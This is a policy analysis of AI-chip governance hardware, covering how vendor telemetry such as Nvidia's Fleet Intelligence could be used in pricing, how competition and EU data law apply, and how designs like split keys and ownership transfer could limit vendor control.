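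The agreement also forbids customers from sharing performance data about Nvidia's GPUs with third parties without Nvidia's permission. If this applied to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia could compare failure rates across all operators that use the service, while two operators might need its consent to compare theirs.

For Cloud Functions, a service that runs customers' code, Nvidia replaced its general data clause with one that lets it use workload metrics such as GPU run time for invoicing. It could also write a clause that bans any use of Fleet Intelligence data in sales, investment or chip allocation.

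### Negotiating a renewal

Suppose two neoclouds each have 1,000 GPUs and need to renew an annual software subscription. Their tenants pay by the hour, and pay $0.50 an hour more for a GPU that comes with the vendor's software. The first neocloud's GPUs are in use 90 per cent of the time and the second's 50 per cent. With 8,760 hours in a year, the software is worth:

Busy neocloud: 0.9 × 8,760 × $0.50 = $3,942 per GPU

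Quiet neocloud: 0.5 × 8,760 × $0.50 = $2,190 per GPU

The vendor knows that one of the two neoclouds is busy, but both say that half their GPUs are idle. If it asks both for $3,942 per GPU, only the busy one renews and the vendor earns $3.94 million. If it asks both for $2,190, both renew and it earns $4.38 million. It therefore offers the lower price, and the busy neocloud pays $1,752 less per GPU than it would have accepted.

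With telemetry, the vendor can charge each neocloud the full value of the software.

| | Without telemetry | With telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Busy neocloud pays | $2.19 million | $3.94 million |
| Quiet neocloud pays | $2.19 million | $2.19 million |
| Vendor earns | $4.38 million | $6.13 million |

The busy neocloud pays about $1.75 million more a year for the same software. If it had shared its utilisation figures only because the vendor required them for export compliance, charging it more would be commercial misuse as defined here.

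Charging different prices, like locking features, can lead to a sale that would not otherwise happen. With two busy neoclouds and one quiet one, a vendor without telemetry would earn $7.88 million by charging $3,942 and only $6.57 million by charging $2,190, so it would choose the higher price and the quiet neocloud would not buy the software. With telemetry, the vendor could offer the quiet neocloud a lower price, and the busy ones would pay no more than before.

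The example probably overstates the vendor's advantage. A vendor can learn something about demand from a neocloud's orders, rental prices and published accounts, so telemetry adds less than the table implies. To charge the software's full value, the vendor also needs to be able to make a final offer. A neocloud that could easily switch to other software would pay less, however much the vendor knew about its business.

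### When the vendor also competes with its customers or invests in them

Nvidia has a stronger reason than an ordinary supplier to study neoclouds because it also sells cloud services. Nvidia (2025) publishes separate terms for DGX Cloud, which offers access to GPUs much as a neocloud does. If Nvidia could see that neoclouds' GPUs were fully used in Norway but half idle in Spain, it would know where to expand DGX Cloud. The neoclouds would have no comparable data on Nvidia's fleet.

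Nvidia has also risked more than $170 billion backing neoclouds, according to a report by The Information cited in *Huang* (Dina 2026). An investor can legitimately ask a company it backs for utilisation figures. The problem arises if Nvidia uses another neocloud's telemetry to help a company it backs, for example by telling that company which region has a shortage. Nvidia's investments also give it a reason for restraint, since it could lose money if it squeezed neoclouds until they failed.

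When chips are scarce, a vendor could also use telemetry to help decide who gets them. Sending new GPUs to operators that keep their existing ones busy might be efficient. But the vendor could use the same figures to spot a customer moving work to a rival's chips, and then put that customer at the back of the queue.

Under the requirement, a neocloud in Norway will have to use Fleet Intelligence, while an American competitor with the same chips won't. Export control explains the difference, because the smuggling risk is mainly abroad. The Norwegian company would still be at a disadvantage if Nvidia's sales or cloud staff could see its data.

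There is no public evidence that Nvidia has used Fleet Intelligence data against a customer. This is only mildly reassuring, because the requirement is days old and customers would struggle to detect such misuse. A neocloud that received a high quote couldn't easily tell whether Nvidia had looked at its utilisation or simply raised prices.

### Amazon's promise not to use sellers' data

European regulators have dealt with a similar conflict at Amazon, which runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells its own goods there. In November 2020 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Amazon was using sellers' non-public data, including orders, revenues and the number of visits to their offers, to guide its own retail business. The Commission thought this let Amazon avoid some of the normal risks of retail competition, since it could focus on products that others had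 already shown would sell.

Amazon disagreed, but in December 2022 it accepted binding commitments, and the Commission closed the case without finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use non-public data from independent sellers in its retail business. The ban applies to employees and automated tools, and covers both combined and individual sellers' data. It lasts five years, and an independent trustee monitors compliance. If Amazon breaks its promise, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover without first proving a breach of competition law.

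A similar commitment from Nvidia would stop DGX Cloud from using neoclouds' telemetry. It should also cover combined figures, because DGX Cloud could tell from an average utilisation of 95 per cent across all German neoclouds that Germany needed more capacity, even if Nvidia had removed every company's name.

Amazon's commitment would not solve the renewal problem, however, because it stops Amazon from using the data to compete with sellers but not from using it to decide what to charge them. A commitment for chip vendors would need to cover pricing and chip allocation too.

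### Whether the EU Data Act protects operators

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, comes closer to covering price negotiations. Under Article 4(13), a company that holds non-personal data from a connected product may use it only under a contract with the product's user. The company must not use the data to learn about the user's finances, assets, production methods or use of the product in a way that could undermine the user's commercial position in its own markets. One example in the Act's preamble is using knowledge of a farm's performance against the farmer in negotiations to buy the harvest.

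Utilisation figures fit this description well, but the Act's definition of a connected product may exclude many AI chips. It leaves out equipment whose primary function is to store, process or transmit data for anyone other than the user. A user is someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it temporarily or receives a related service.

| Who uses the GPUs | Whose data they mainly process | Likely effect of Article 4(13) |
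|---|---|---|
| A German carmaker that trains models on its own GPUs | The carmaker's | Protects the carmaker |
| A German neocloud that rents GPUs by the hour | Its tenants' | Probably doesn't protect the neocloud |
| A German laboratory that leases a whole cluster for two years | The laboratory's | May protect the laboratory as a user |

The ban probably doesn't protect the companies that must use Fleet Intelligence, at least when they rent GPUs to others, because the definition depends on whose data the product processes. A neocloud could argue that a GPU's primary function depends on its design and not on who rents it, since the same H100 can serve a carmaker or a neocloud and it would be odd if its legal status changed with each sale. But it is hard to judge from the design alone whose data a GPU will process. The ban also doesn't help neoclouds in Malaysia or India, because it protects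 users in the EU.

If the vendor used telemetry to charge the carmaker $1,752 more a year for each of 500 GPUs, the carmaker would lose $876,000 a year. A court might doubt that this could undermine a large carmaker's position in the car market. The same increase per GPU would hurt a neocloud much more, since renting out GPUs is its main business.

Changes to the Data Act may not close this gap. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, mainly concerned trade secrets, switching between cloud providers and governments' access to company data. They didn't remove the ban in Article 4(13) or extend it to neoclouds, though the final text may differ.

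A neocloud may get more help from Article 13, which covers unfair data terms that one company imposes on another and doesn't depend on the definition of a connected product. The article presumes a term is unfair if it lets the stronger party use the other's data in a way that significantly harms the other's legitimate interests, especially when the data are commercially sensitive. Unfair terms aren't binding, so a German neocloud could challenge a term Nvidia imposed that allowed the company to use the neocloud's utilisation figures in pricing. Nvidia's general cloud agreement specifies Delaware law and California courts, so the neocloud might first have to show that the Data Act applied to its contract.

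## Market power and competition law

An operator that dislikes a vendor's data terms, transfer fees or repair rules can threaten to buy other chips, but the threat is credible only if the operator can afford to leave. An operator's switching cost is what it would spend or lose by moving to another vendor, apart from the price of the new chips. For AI chips, this includes the cost of rewriting and testing software, training staff, replacing network equipment and running two systems during the move.

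### How much a customer will put up with

Take an operator that is about to replace its fleet and expects to keep the next 10,000 chips for four years. A rival sells an equivalent chip at the same price. Switching would cost the operator $25 million for software, $5 million for training, $10 million for network equipment and $20 million in lost rental income, or $60 million in total. Spread over the new fleet, that is:

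$60 million ÷ (10,000 chips × 4 years) = $1,500 per chip per year

As with Anderson's law firm, the vendor can charge up to $1,500 more than the rival before the operator gains by leaving. It can raise its price by this amount or impose restrictions that cost the operator as much, such as a $900 repair contract and a resale ban that costs the operator $600. A fully used chip rented at $3 an hour earns $26,280 a year, so the operator would lose almost 6 per cent of a year's rental income.

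The limit rises if the vendor's chip is better, so the operator will tolerate $2,500 if the rival's chip would earn $1,000 a year less. The limit falls if switching gets cheaper, and would be $750 if AI coding tools helped cut the total switching cost to $30 million.

An operator may also be able to move only part of its work. Suppose half the chips run finished models, which would cost $10 million to move, and the other half train new ones, which would cost $50 million to move. The limit is then $500 a year for each chip in the first half and $2,500 for each chip in the second. A vendor that charges $1,500 for every chip loses the first half. Telemetry may let the vendor tell the two kinds of work apart, in which case it could charge each half its own limit and lose neither.

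A company buying its first AI chips has no existing system to switch from. It can bargain over later charges before it commits, but only if it knows about them.

### Nvidia's position and its customers' alternatives

Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in a single quarter and forecast about $108 billion for the next, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026). AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in selling GPUs to other companies, took in about $35 billion in all of 2025. Analysts commonly estimate that Nvidia received 80 to 90 per cent of spending on AI accelerators in 2025.

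Nvidia's share looks smaller if the market includes chips that cloud companies design for themselves. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia accounted for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The choice of measure could matter in court because EU law normally presumes that a company with more than half of a market is dominant, while US courts have often wanted around 70 per cent before they infer monopoly power.

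Large buyers have bargaining power. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, if the two companies met certain targets. The same month Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips. A company placing orders that large could probably refuse a resale ban or insist on using its own attestation verifier.

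A neocloud with 10,000 GPUs has much less power. Its tenants often ask for Nvidia's chips because their software uses CUDA, and it may also depend on Nvidia for finance. But even small operators don't accept all of Nvidia's terms. In July 2026 Nvidia introduced the AI Compute Partnership, under which it promised to rent back capacity that a cloud company couldn't sell and took a share of the company's revenue. Nvidia told some of these customers that they could rent chips only to tenants it approved, according to The American Bazaar, citing Reuters and The Wall Street Journal. Some cloud companies objected that they should choose their own tenants. Nvidia employees worried about the company's control over customers and about attracting antitrust scrutiny.

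Nvidia paused some of the deals less than two months after the launch, though it says the business model is still in place. The restriction was contractual and involved no governance hardware. Attestation and operating licences could make a similar restriction much easier to enforce, and a vendor could present tenant approval as a check for smugglers. CSET's certified third party might turn away a front company, but it would have no reason to share Nvidia's reported preference for several small AI companies over one large one.

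Competition over licence fees is easier to see in virtualisation. AMD charges no separate licence fee for MxGPU, its technology for sharing a GPU between virtual machines, and in 2025 it released an open-source driver for some of its Instinct AI chips. Intel has also sold data-centre GPUs with virtualisation included. A company with 1,000 virtual workstations would pay Nvidia $250,000 a year in licence fees at the April 2025 list price.

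Nvidia can charge for virtualisation that its rivals include at no extra charge, which suggests that customers value its software or would find it expensive to leave. Outsiders can't easily separate these two explanations. Free virtualisation also matters less to companies that train large models, because they mostly use whole GPUs. Customers of any vendor may still have to pay another company for the software that runs their VMs.

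### Does a mandate add to the vendor's power?

Some people familiar with the industry would say that governance hardware changes little, because vendors already control the firmware and drivers. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all sign firmware for their chips, so an operator that switches between them still depends on a vendor's signature. A vendor that wanted to block resale or charge for features could already do so.

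Critics of mandates reply that having the technical means does not ensure that customers will accept the result. A mandate removes customers' right to refuse the function, applies to every vendor at once, and lets vendors justify each restriction on security grounds. The commercial precedents partly support both sides.

| Precedent | What customers could do | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Intel On Demand | Leave the features off or buy another processor | Technical control doesn't guarantee that a scheme will last |
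| Nvidia's vGPU licences | Use whole GPUs or a rival's product | A vendor in a strong position needs no mandate to charge |
| Nouveau's missing firmware | Use Nvidia's driver | A signature can exclude a product without any public rule |
| Dell's processor lock | Buy a server from HPE | A mandate that required such locks would remove the alternative |
| Deere's repair software | Very little without a dealer | A public rule can help a company defend a restriction |

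Nouveau and the vGPU licences show that Nvidia could exclude a product or charge for one without a mandate. Intel On Demand gives the critics moderate support. It is plausible, but unproven, that customers' refusal helped to end it. If it did, a mandate would have removed a real restraint.

When all vendors act at once, the danger depends on whether they compete to offer the least restrictive version. If a location check costs $400 per chip per year whichever vendor the operator chooses, the first vendor in the example above can still charge only $1,500 more than its rival, so the mandate alone hasn't increased its power. But if the rival uses the mandate to add $700 of unrelated charges, the first vendor can add $2,200 before the operator leaves.

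A mandate could also reduce the number of competitors. If each vendor had to spend $50 million developing and certifying a mechanism, the cost would be $10 per chip for a vendor selling 5 million chips and $1,000 per chip for one selling 50,000. Nvidia could absorb the expense far more easily than a start-up could. A shared open design would reduce the difference in cost per chip.

The critics' strongest argument concerns the security justification. Deere's alleged use of emissions rules to oppose open repair tools is a close precedent, although no court ruled on the allegation. Fleet Intelligence is a more complicated case. Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds although no statute required it, probably under political pressure, and a neocloud that refuses may now appear to be hiding something.

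On balance, a mandate would add little to the technical capabilities of a vendor like Nvidia, but it could lead customers to accept considerably more from the vendor. How much more depends heavily on the mandate's wording. Huizenga's June text, which includes an audit option, would leave many customers some right to refuse.

### When a vendor controls the aftermarket

A monopolist doesn't break US antitrust law just by charging high prices. A customer or competitor normally has to show that the vendor used its power to exclude competition. The most useful precedent for governance hardware is *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision.

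Kodak sold photocopiers and microfilm equipment. Independent companies began to service the machines, often for less than Kodak charged. In the mid-1980s Kodak stopped selling parts to these companies and sold them only to owners who bought Kodak's service or repaired their own machines. The independent companies sued in 1987, arguing that Kodak was tying, which means refusing to sell one product (here, parts) unless the customer also buys another (service).

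Kodak replied that it couldn't have harmful power over repairs because it faced strong competition in selling machines, and buyers would choose another brand if it overcharged for service. The Court voted 6–3 to let the case go to trial. It reasoned that buyers may struggle to work out a machine's lifetime cost in advance, and that owners may put up with higher service prices if switching is expensive. A company could therefore hold power in the aftermarket (the market for parts and services after the sale) even if it lacked power over the original product.

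A chip vendor could be in much the same position as Kodak if it sold an operator 10,000 GPUs and then issued a firmware update that let only customers with its repair contract re-enrol a repaired GPU. Re-enrolment would correspond to Kodak's parts, and the repair contract to its service. Even a small vendor could face such a claim, because its share of new chip sales wouldn't decide the case.

The claim would be much weaker if the vendor had disclosed the condition before the sale. Since 1992, US courts have mostly read *Kodak* narrowly and looked for a change of policy or for costs that buyers couldn't reasonably have foreseen. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected an aftermarket claim partly because Epic hadn't shown that iPhone buyers were unaware of Apple's restrictions. A clear contract could therefore protect a vendor that imposes harsh terms, but a buyer could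 dispute whether a vague clause about "future compliance updates" disclosed the condition.

| Conduct | Likely claim | Main difficulty for the customer or rival |
|---|---|---|
| Re-enrolling only chips with the vendor's repair contract | Tying | Weaker if the vendor disclosed the condition before the sale |
| Refusing to sign a rival's safe firmware | Refusal to deal | US law rarely requires a company to help a competitor |
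| Adding a transfer fee to chips already sold | Abuse of aftermarket power | A high fee alone isn't illegal in the United States |
| Delivering late to customers that buy rival chips | Exclusive dealing | Proving that the purchase caused the delay |

US and European law differ most on refusals to deal. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court emphasised that even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with. An important exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a ski company ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller rival. Nouveau's developers would have struggled to use that exception, because Nvidia had never supplied signed reclocking firmware for the affected cards and so had no earlier arrangement to end.

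The EU's highest court took a broader view in a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make it work with an app from the energy company Enel X that helped drivers find charging points. The court held that a dominant company's refusal can be an abuse even if the app can survive without the platform, provided the company built the platform for other developers. Google could justify a refusal if the app would threaten the platform's security. If the only obstacle was the lack of a necessary template, Google had to write one within a reasonable time and could charge a suitable fee.

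For AI chips, that reasoning could help a company that needs a vendor to add its independent driver or network card to an attestation list. It would help less with replacement firmware if the vendor had always kept its firmware closed. The outcome of such cases may well depend on whether the company seeks access to an open platform or a closed component.

### Security reasons and legal mandates

A vendor accused of excluding a rival will probably say it was protecting the chip. In both systems, a real security benefit counts in the vendor's favour, but the vendor needs evidence of it, and its case is weaker if a less restrictive measure would achieve the same benefit. Kodak argued it had to control repairs to protect the quality of its service. The Supreme Court doubted this because Kodak let owners repair their own machines. A chip vendor that trusted its dealers with a signing tool but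 refused it to an equally secure independent workshop would have a similar problem.

The European case of *Hilti* (1991) is even closer. Hilti made nail guns and tried to keep customers from using other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. The court noted that Britain had authorities to enforce its product safety laws and that Hilti could have complained to them. It said a dominant company should not act on its own to remove products it considers dangerous from the market. By the same logic, a vendor that suspects a rival's firmware could help smugglers should take its evidence to the export authority.

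An export mandate would weaken this objection because it could give the vendor a formal role in enforcement. How much the mandate would protect the vendor depends on what it requires.

If a US rule ordered vendors to reject all independently repaired chips, a court would be unlikely to punish a vendor for obeying. US courts are reluctant to find that a federal law has displaced antitrust law unless the two clearly conflict. They found such a conflict in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), which concerned the sale of newly issued shares, an activity the securities regulator closely supervised. A rule that only required vendors to "secure" their chips would conflict with antitrust law far less, because a vendor could comply without excluding competitors.

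Under EU law, whether a company can defend its conduct by pointing to regulation depends on whether the regulation left it free to act differently. Deutsche Telekom argued that a German regulator had approved its prices for telephone lines, but the EU's highest court upheld a fine in 2010 because the company could still have changed its prices to customers and avoided harming competitors. A vendor operating under Huizenga's text would have even more freedom, since the text lets Commerce accept several kinds of mechanism. If the vendor chose the one that shut out independent workshops, it would have difficulty using the law as a defence. The vendor's position is less clear if Commerce examined and approved its whole design, including the exclusion.

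Competition litigation would be slow. The Kodak case took ten years from the first complaint to the 1997 appeal ruling that upheld most of the independent companies' victory. A GPU bought at the start of a case that long would probably be scrapped within five years.

### The inquiries into Nvidia

Competition authorities are already examining Nvidia, but nothing public suggests that any are looking at governance hardware. The most relevant inquiry is the US Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden. It covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. In November, Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, relayed the site's report that three Justice Department proceedings might concern Nvidia, one of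 them an antitrust investigation. The department has not publicly accused Nvidia of an antitrust violation.

The department is also asking about two transactions, one of which is Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan reports that officials want to know whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

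The other is Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with the chip designer Groq in December 2025. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leading staff without buying the company. The department has formally asked Nvidia for information about whether it chose this structure to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia argues that the licence isn't exclusive and that Groq still exists. The case matters here because Groq was one of the companies offering customers an alternative to Nvidia's chips.

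France may reach a decision sooner. Its competition authority raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 and later opened a separate case on the company. In July 2026 the authority's head of investigations said it was "nearing the end of the investigation" but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). A 2024 study by the authority had warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. Dependence isn't an offence, so the authority would also have to show that Nvidia abused it. On 4 December the authority co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition officials on the inputs that AI companies need, though its announcement doesn't mention Nvidia (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*).

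The European Commission has taken a smaller role. In December 2024 it unconditionally cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among GPUs. The same month, Reuters reported that Commission officials were asking whether Nvidia bundled its products. Stan's October 2026 summary of Nvidia's competition cases includes the French inquiry but no formal EU case.

China's inquiry concerns promises Nvidia made to get approval to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment. China's regulator imposed seven conditions in April 2020 and kept two of them confidential, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). The published conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers and banned it from forcing them to buy GPUs and network equipment together. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that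 Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law and said it would investigate further. Two months later the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of US chip companies. It is unclear whether China has formally closed its Nvidia investigation.

The Chinese conditions show how a competition authority can ban tying before it happens. But another government can limit what such conditions achieve, as the US did when its export controls restricted the same sales that China had told Nvidia to continue.

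### Did buyers fear slower deliveries?

In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that some of Nvidia's customers were afraid of being seen with its competitors. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder, told the paper that many companies would deny having met Groq if Nvidia found out, because they feared Nvidia would deliver their chips more slowly. Later that year Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia penalised buyers that didn't use its chips exclusively.

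Nvidia denies winning business this way. It said in 2024 that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best, and Huang told investors that the company tried to allocate scarce chips fairly. No public evidence shows that Nvidia delayed an order as punishment. Ross, Groq's founder, was a competitor describing other companies' fears, which is weak evidence of what Nvidia did. His interests have since changed, because Nvidia hired him as part of the December 2025 agreement.

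Fear can influence a purchase even if Nvidia has no such policy. Consider a neocloud that has ordered 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and could save $6 million by buying some additional chips from AMD. It expects to earn $1 an hour from each Nvidia GPU after costs. If Nvidia delivered the order 90 days late, the neocloud would lose:

10,000 × 90 × 24 × $1 = $21.6 million

The buyer should turn AMD down if it thinks the purchase raises the probability of such a delay by more than 28 percentage points, since 28 per cent of $21.6 million is about $6 million. A manager who has heard rumours but seen no proof might reasonably estimate a larger or smaller increase.

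Investigators could test the claim by using Nvidia's order records to compare delivery times for similar customers that did and didn't buy rival chips. They would have to allow for order size, payment dates and whether the customer's building was ready, since Nvidia might sensibly send chips first to a site that can switch them on. Customers can't make this comparison because each one sees only its own deliveries.

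## Designs and rules that limit vendor control

A competition case can take longer than a chip lasts, so giving the vendor less control from the start would help. Engineers can divide the keys and reduce the data that leaves the chip, and legislators can restrict what the vendor does with the powers it keeps.

### Separate keys for permission and products

The most direct safeguard is to use separate keys for permission to run and for paid features. CSET's certified third party would sign operating licences with a governance key, and the vendor would sign feature licences with a product key. The chip would check each licence separately. In a dispute over the bill for an on-chip accelerator, the vendor could leave the accelerator locked but couldn't stop the whole chip.

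Existing designs divide keys in a similar way. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust. In its *Secure Boot*, the early start-up code is checked against the manufacturer's keys and then checks the next stage against the owner's keys. *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018) describes devices in which the vendor's permanent keys control one part of the firmware and the customer's keys control the rest.

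If the vendor's code runs first, the vendor could release a version that checks for a current repair contract before it reads the governance licence. Separate keys therefore work only if someone independent reviews that code, which is easier when it is short. The third party also has to protect its key, since a thief could use it to license smuggled chips.

### Approval by several parties

A chip can also require several signatures before it accepts a change to its rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version for agreements between states. Every approver must sign a new set of rules, which expires after a period such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the existing rules, so no single approver can make them lapse by refusing to sign.

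The number of required signatures strongly affects how much a vendor can misuse the hardware commercially. Suppose the approvers are the vendor, the Commerce Department and the certified third party. If all three must sign, the vendor can't add a resale fee alone, but it can block a change that would help independent workshops. If any two are enough, the vendor needs the support of one other approver to impose a rule or block one.

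Requiring every signature can also delay urgent security fixes. If each of five approvers independently has a 95 per cent chance of signing on time, the chance that all five do is:

0.95⁵ = 77 per cent

The chance that at least three do is 99.9 per cent. Either way, the vendor normally writes the firmware, so if it refuses to write a change, the other approvers may have nothing to sign. A shared-key scheme would also have to require the vendor to supply the code.

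### Firmware that outsiders can inspect

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that the governance parts of a chip should be fully open source. It also suggests that companies publish existing modules, such as the firmware for Nvidia's GSP, the processor that Nouveau now relies on. Outsiders could then check the code for hidden commercial conditions. Publishing the code wouldn't let a smuggler run an altered version, because the chip could still reject any version without the right signatures.

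Published code doesn't prove that a chip was built to match it. Petrie and colleagues propose taking sample components apart to compare them with the design documents, which destroys the samples. In *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 paper for EFF, Schoen warned that security hardware could leak private information through attestation certificates. An audit would therefore also need to cover the proprietary fields in Nvidia's attestation reports.

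Vendors may resist publishing their code because it reveals trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest putting the governance functions in a dedicated block of the chip, which the vendor could publish while keeping the rest closed. This would expose less of the vendor's design, but auditors would still have to check that the closed parts couldn't bypass the open block.

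### Independent checks and yes-or-no answers

Whoever runs the verifier learns about the chips and can delay a result. CSET recommends that regulators let each company choose its own location verification method during a testing period. BIS, the export control agency, could then require the best method or continue to let companies choose. An operator could use an independent service from the start if the vendor supplied the certificates and reference values that the service needed.

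CSET also wants one body to keep track of each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. It lists BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties as options. If the chip designers kept these records, a vendor would learn about every resale of its chips, even with a third party running the landmark servers. The third party should therefore keep the records as well, to limit the vendor's commercial leverage.

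A verifier may be able to confirm a chip's location without seeing the underlying measurements. In one of Petrie and colleagues' designs, the chip measures its own distance from a landmark and signs only a statement that it is in an allowed area. The chip doesn't have to identify itself to the landmark, so the landmark's owner can't selectively ignore one operator's chips. The chip could also accept landmarks run by several governments. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a landmark's owner could still refuse to answer anonymous signals.

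The same approach could replace most telemetry. If a GPU reported only whether it had done any work that day, a vendor's sales team could learn little about demand, because the answer would almost always be yes.

A yes-or-no answer, however, would hide details that might help investigators find a smuggler, such as a sudden change in a GPU's power use. Investigators would also have to trust the chip's own calculation, whereas a server that times a signed reply makes the measurement itself. A reasonable compromise is to keep detailed records at the operator's site and let an inspector demand them when an answer looks wrong.

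### Licences that survive the vendor

If operating licences become compulsory, a chip should accept them from more than one issuer. Petrie and colleagues describe a system in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough. Customers' chips would then keep working if the vendor went bankrupt, but a smuggler would only need to deceive the least careful issuer.

Another option is to let a chip do some work without a licence. Petrie and colleagues call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. It might allow small clusters, or particular AI models that an authority has approved as safe. If the limit were eight connected GPUs and the licence issuer closed, a neocloud with 10,000 GPUs could keep running them as 1,250 separate servers. It could serve many finished models but couldn't run a large training job.

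Smuggled chips would get the same allowance, and the chip would have to check that its owner hadn't secretly joined the small clusters. Mistakes would also be hard to fix, because an operator content with the baseline could refuse later updates.

A vendor could instead deposit its signing tools and source code with the third party, for use only if the vendor goes out of business or abandons a product. This needs little new hardware, but it creates another place from which someone could steal the signing key. The third party could reduce that risk by dividing the key among several organisations.

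### Transferring a chip to a new owner

An ownership transfer standard would help most with resale. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes a reversible alternative to permanent locks like Dell's. The organisation is adding it to Caliptra, its open-source root of trust.

Caliptra follows a specification written by two Nvidia engineers, Hillier and Zhang, for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Under this specification, a chip's owner has one key that approves firmware and another that unlocks the device.

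1. The Ohio company asks the chip for a challenge and signs it with its unlocking key.
2. The chip checks the signature and deletes its copy of the unlocking key. It moves the firmware key to memory that loses its contents without power.
3. The Ohio company turns the power off and on. This erases its firmware key and returns the chip to a default state, in which only the vendor's keys check firmware.
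4. The Texas company installs its own firmware key.
5. The Texas company adds its own unlocking key, which locks the firmware key in place even when the power goes off.

The vendor doesn't have to approve the sale, and the two owners never have to communicate. This also makes the transfer less secure, because a thief who gets the chip between steps 3 and 4 can install a key first. Hillier and Zhang rely on attestation to expose the theft, since the chip can report whose keys it holds.

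The procedure would also let the Ohio company sell to a smuggler. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a step that could help. The previous owner or the chip's manufacturer must sign the new owner's keys before the chip will accept them. The chip then erases the old owner's code and data, creates a new secret and installs the new keys. It disables the old owner's keys only after the new owner's software has started successfully. A governance version could have the certified third party sign the keys instead. The third party would check the buyer against export rules and have no say over the price.

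Lost keys are harder to deal with. If a bankrupt neocloud couldn't unlock its GPUs, Hillier and Zhang's design would let the vendor remove the old keys during a return or repair. An owner can disable this override only if the vendor offers that option, and if the owner then loses the keys, nobody may be able to recover the chip. OpenTitan's manufacturer can't unlock a chip that still has an owner, so it has less power but also couldn't recover the neocloud's GPUs.

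One possible compromise would use Palmer and colleagues' design, which can require several signatures for an important command. A liquidator and the certified third party could then jointly release the chips without the vendor. The design can also name a successor in advance and reject anyone else, which would suit a bank that had lent money against the GPUs.

Buyers should still check which options a chip uses. OpenTitan has a "fixed owner" version whose ownership can't be transferred. OpenTitan also allows some restrictions that later transfers can't remove, such as tying keys to a single device. Caliptra records each change of state with a one-time fuse bit, so the number of changes is limited.

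None of these standards transfers a software subscription or requires the vendor to sign firmware for the new owner. In Hillier and Zhang's specification, the owner's signature is added to the vendor's and does not replace it. The Texas company could therefore have every key it was entitled to, and its chip could still stop working if the vendor refused to renew a licence.

### The owner override and its central difficulty

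Schoen's paper sets out a more radical limit on outside control, the "owner override" that EFF proposed for trusted computing. With it, an owner physically at the machine could make it sign a report describing whatever software the owner chose. A virus couldn't do this, so a bank could still detect an infection but couldn't turn away a customer for using the wrong browser.

The override would need the owner's credentials, so employers would keep control of their own machines. Schoen accepted that the override would rule out some uses, such as preventing cheating in online games or trusting a computer while distrusting its owner. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen reported that the companies behind trusted computing had so far resisted the idea.

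Export control depends on chips reporting accurately even when their owner doesn't want them to, because the owner may be a smuggler. The override would prevent this use. With it, a smuggler could remove a usage limit and have the chip report that its firmware was unchanged. A location check timed from outside the chip could still work if the chip's private key stayed secret, but if the chip calculated its own yes-or-no answer, the smuggler could make it report a false one.

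The override would also harm customers who rent chips. If a cloud company could make its GPU sign a false report, a hospital renting that GPU would have no reason to trust it with patient records.

Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, argued that the proposal was too broad because it would prevent useful security checks, and too narrow because a company could still favour its own program by hiding a secret in it and refusing to deal with programs that lacked the secret. Bechtold proposed instead to keep the reports true and limit their use by law. A company could reject software for security reasons, but not software as safe as its own. The weakness of this rule is that a company can easily describe a commercial decision as a security one.

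*Owner Override III* (Bechtold, 2004) discusses a variation by Klaus Kursawe and Christian Stüble. The computer would send the report its owner chose, along with an encrypted copy of the true one. If a dispute arose later, a court could have the true report decrypted with help from the security chip's vendor. Bechtold doubted that checking afterwards would always be enough. It would also be too late to keep a GPU from reaching Shenzhen.

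A modified version might suit governance hardware better. The chip could encrypt the true report so that the certified third party could read it immediately, while the operator decided what to show the vendor. An operator that used a rival's approved firmware could then comply with the export rule without telling the vendor. The hospital would also need a true report, so the law would have to specify who was entitled to one.

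### Whether flexHEG solves the problem

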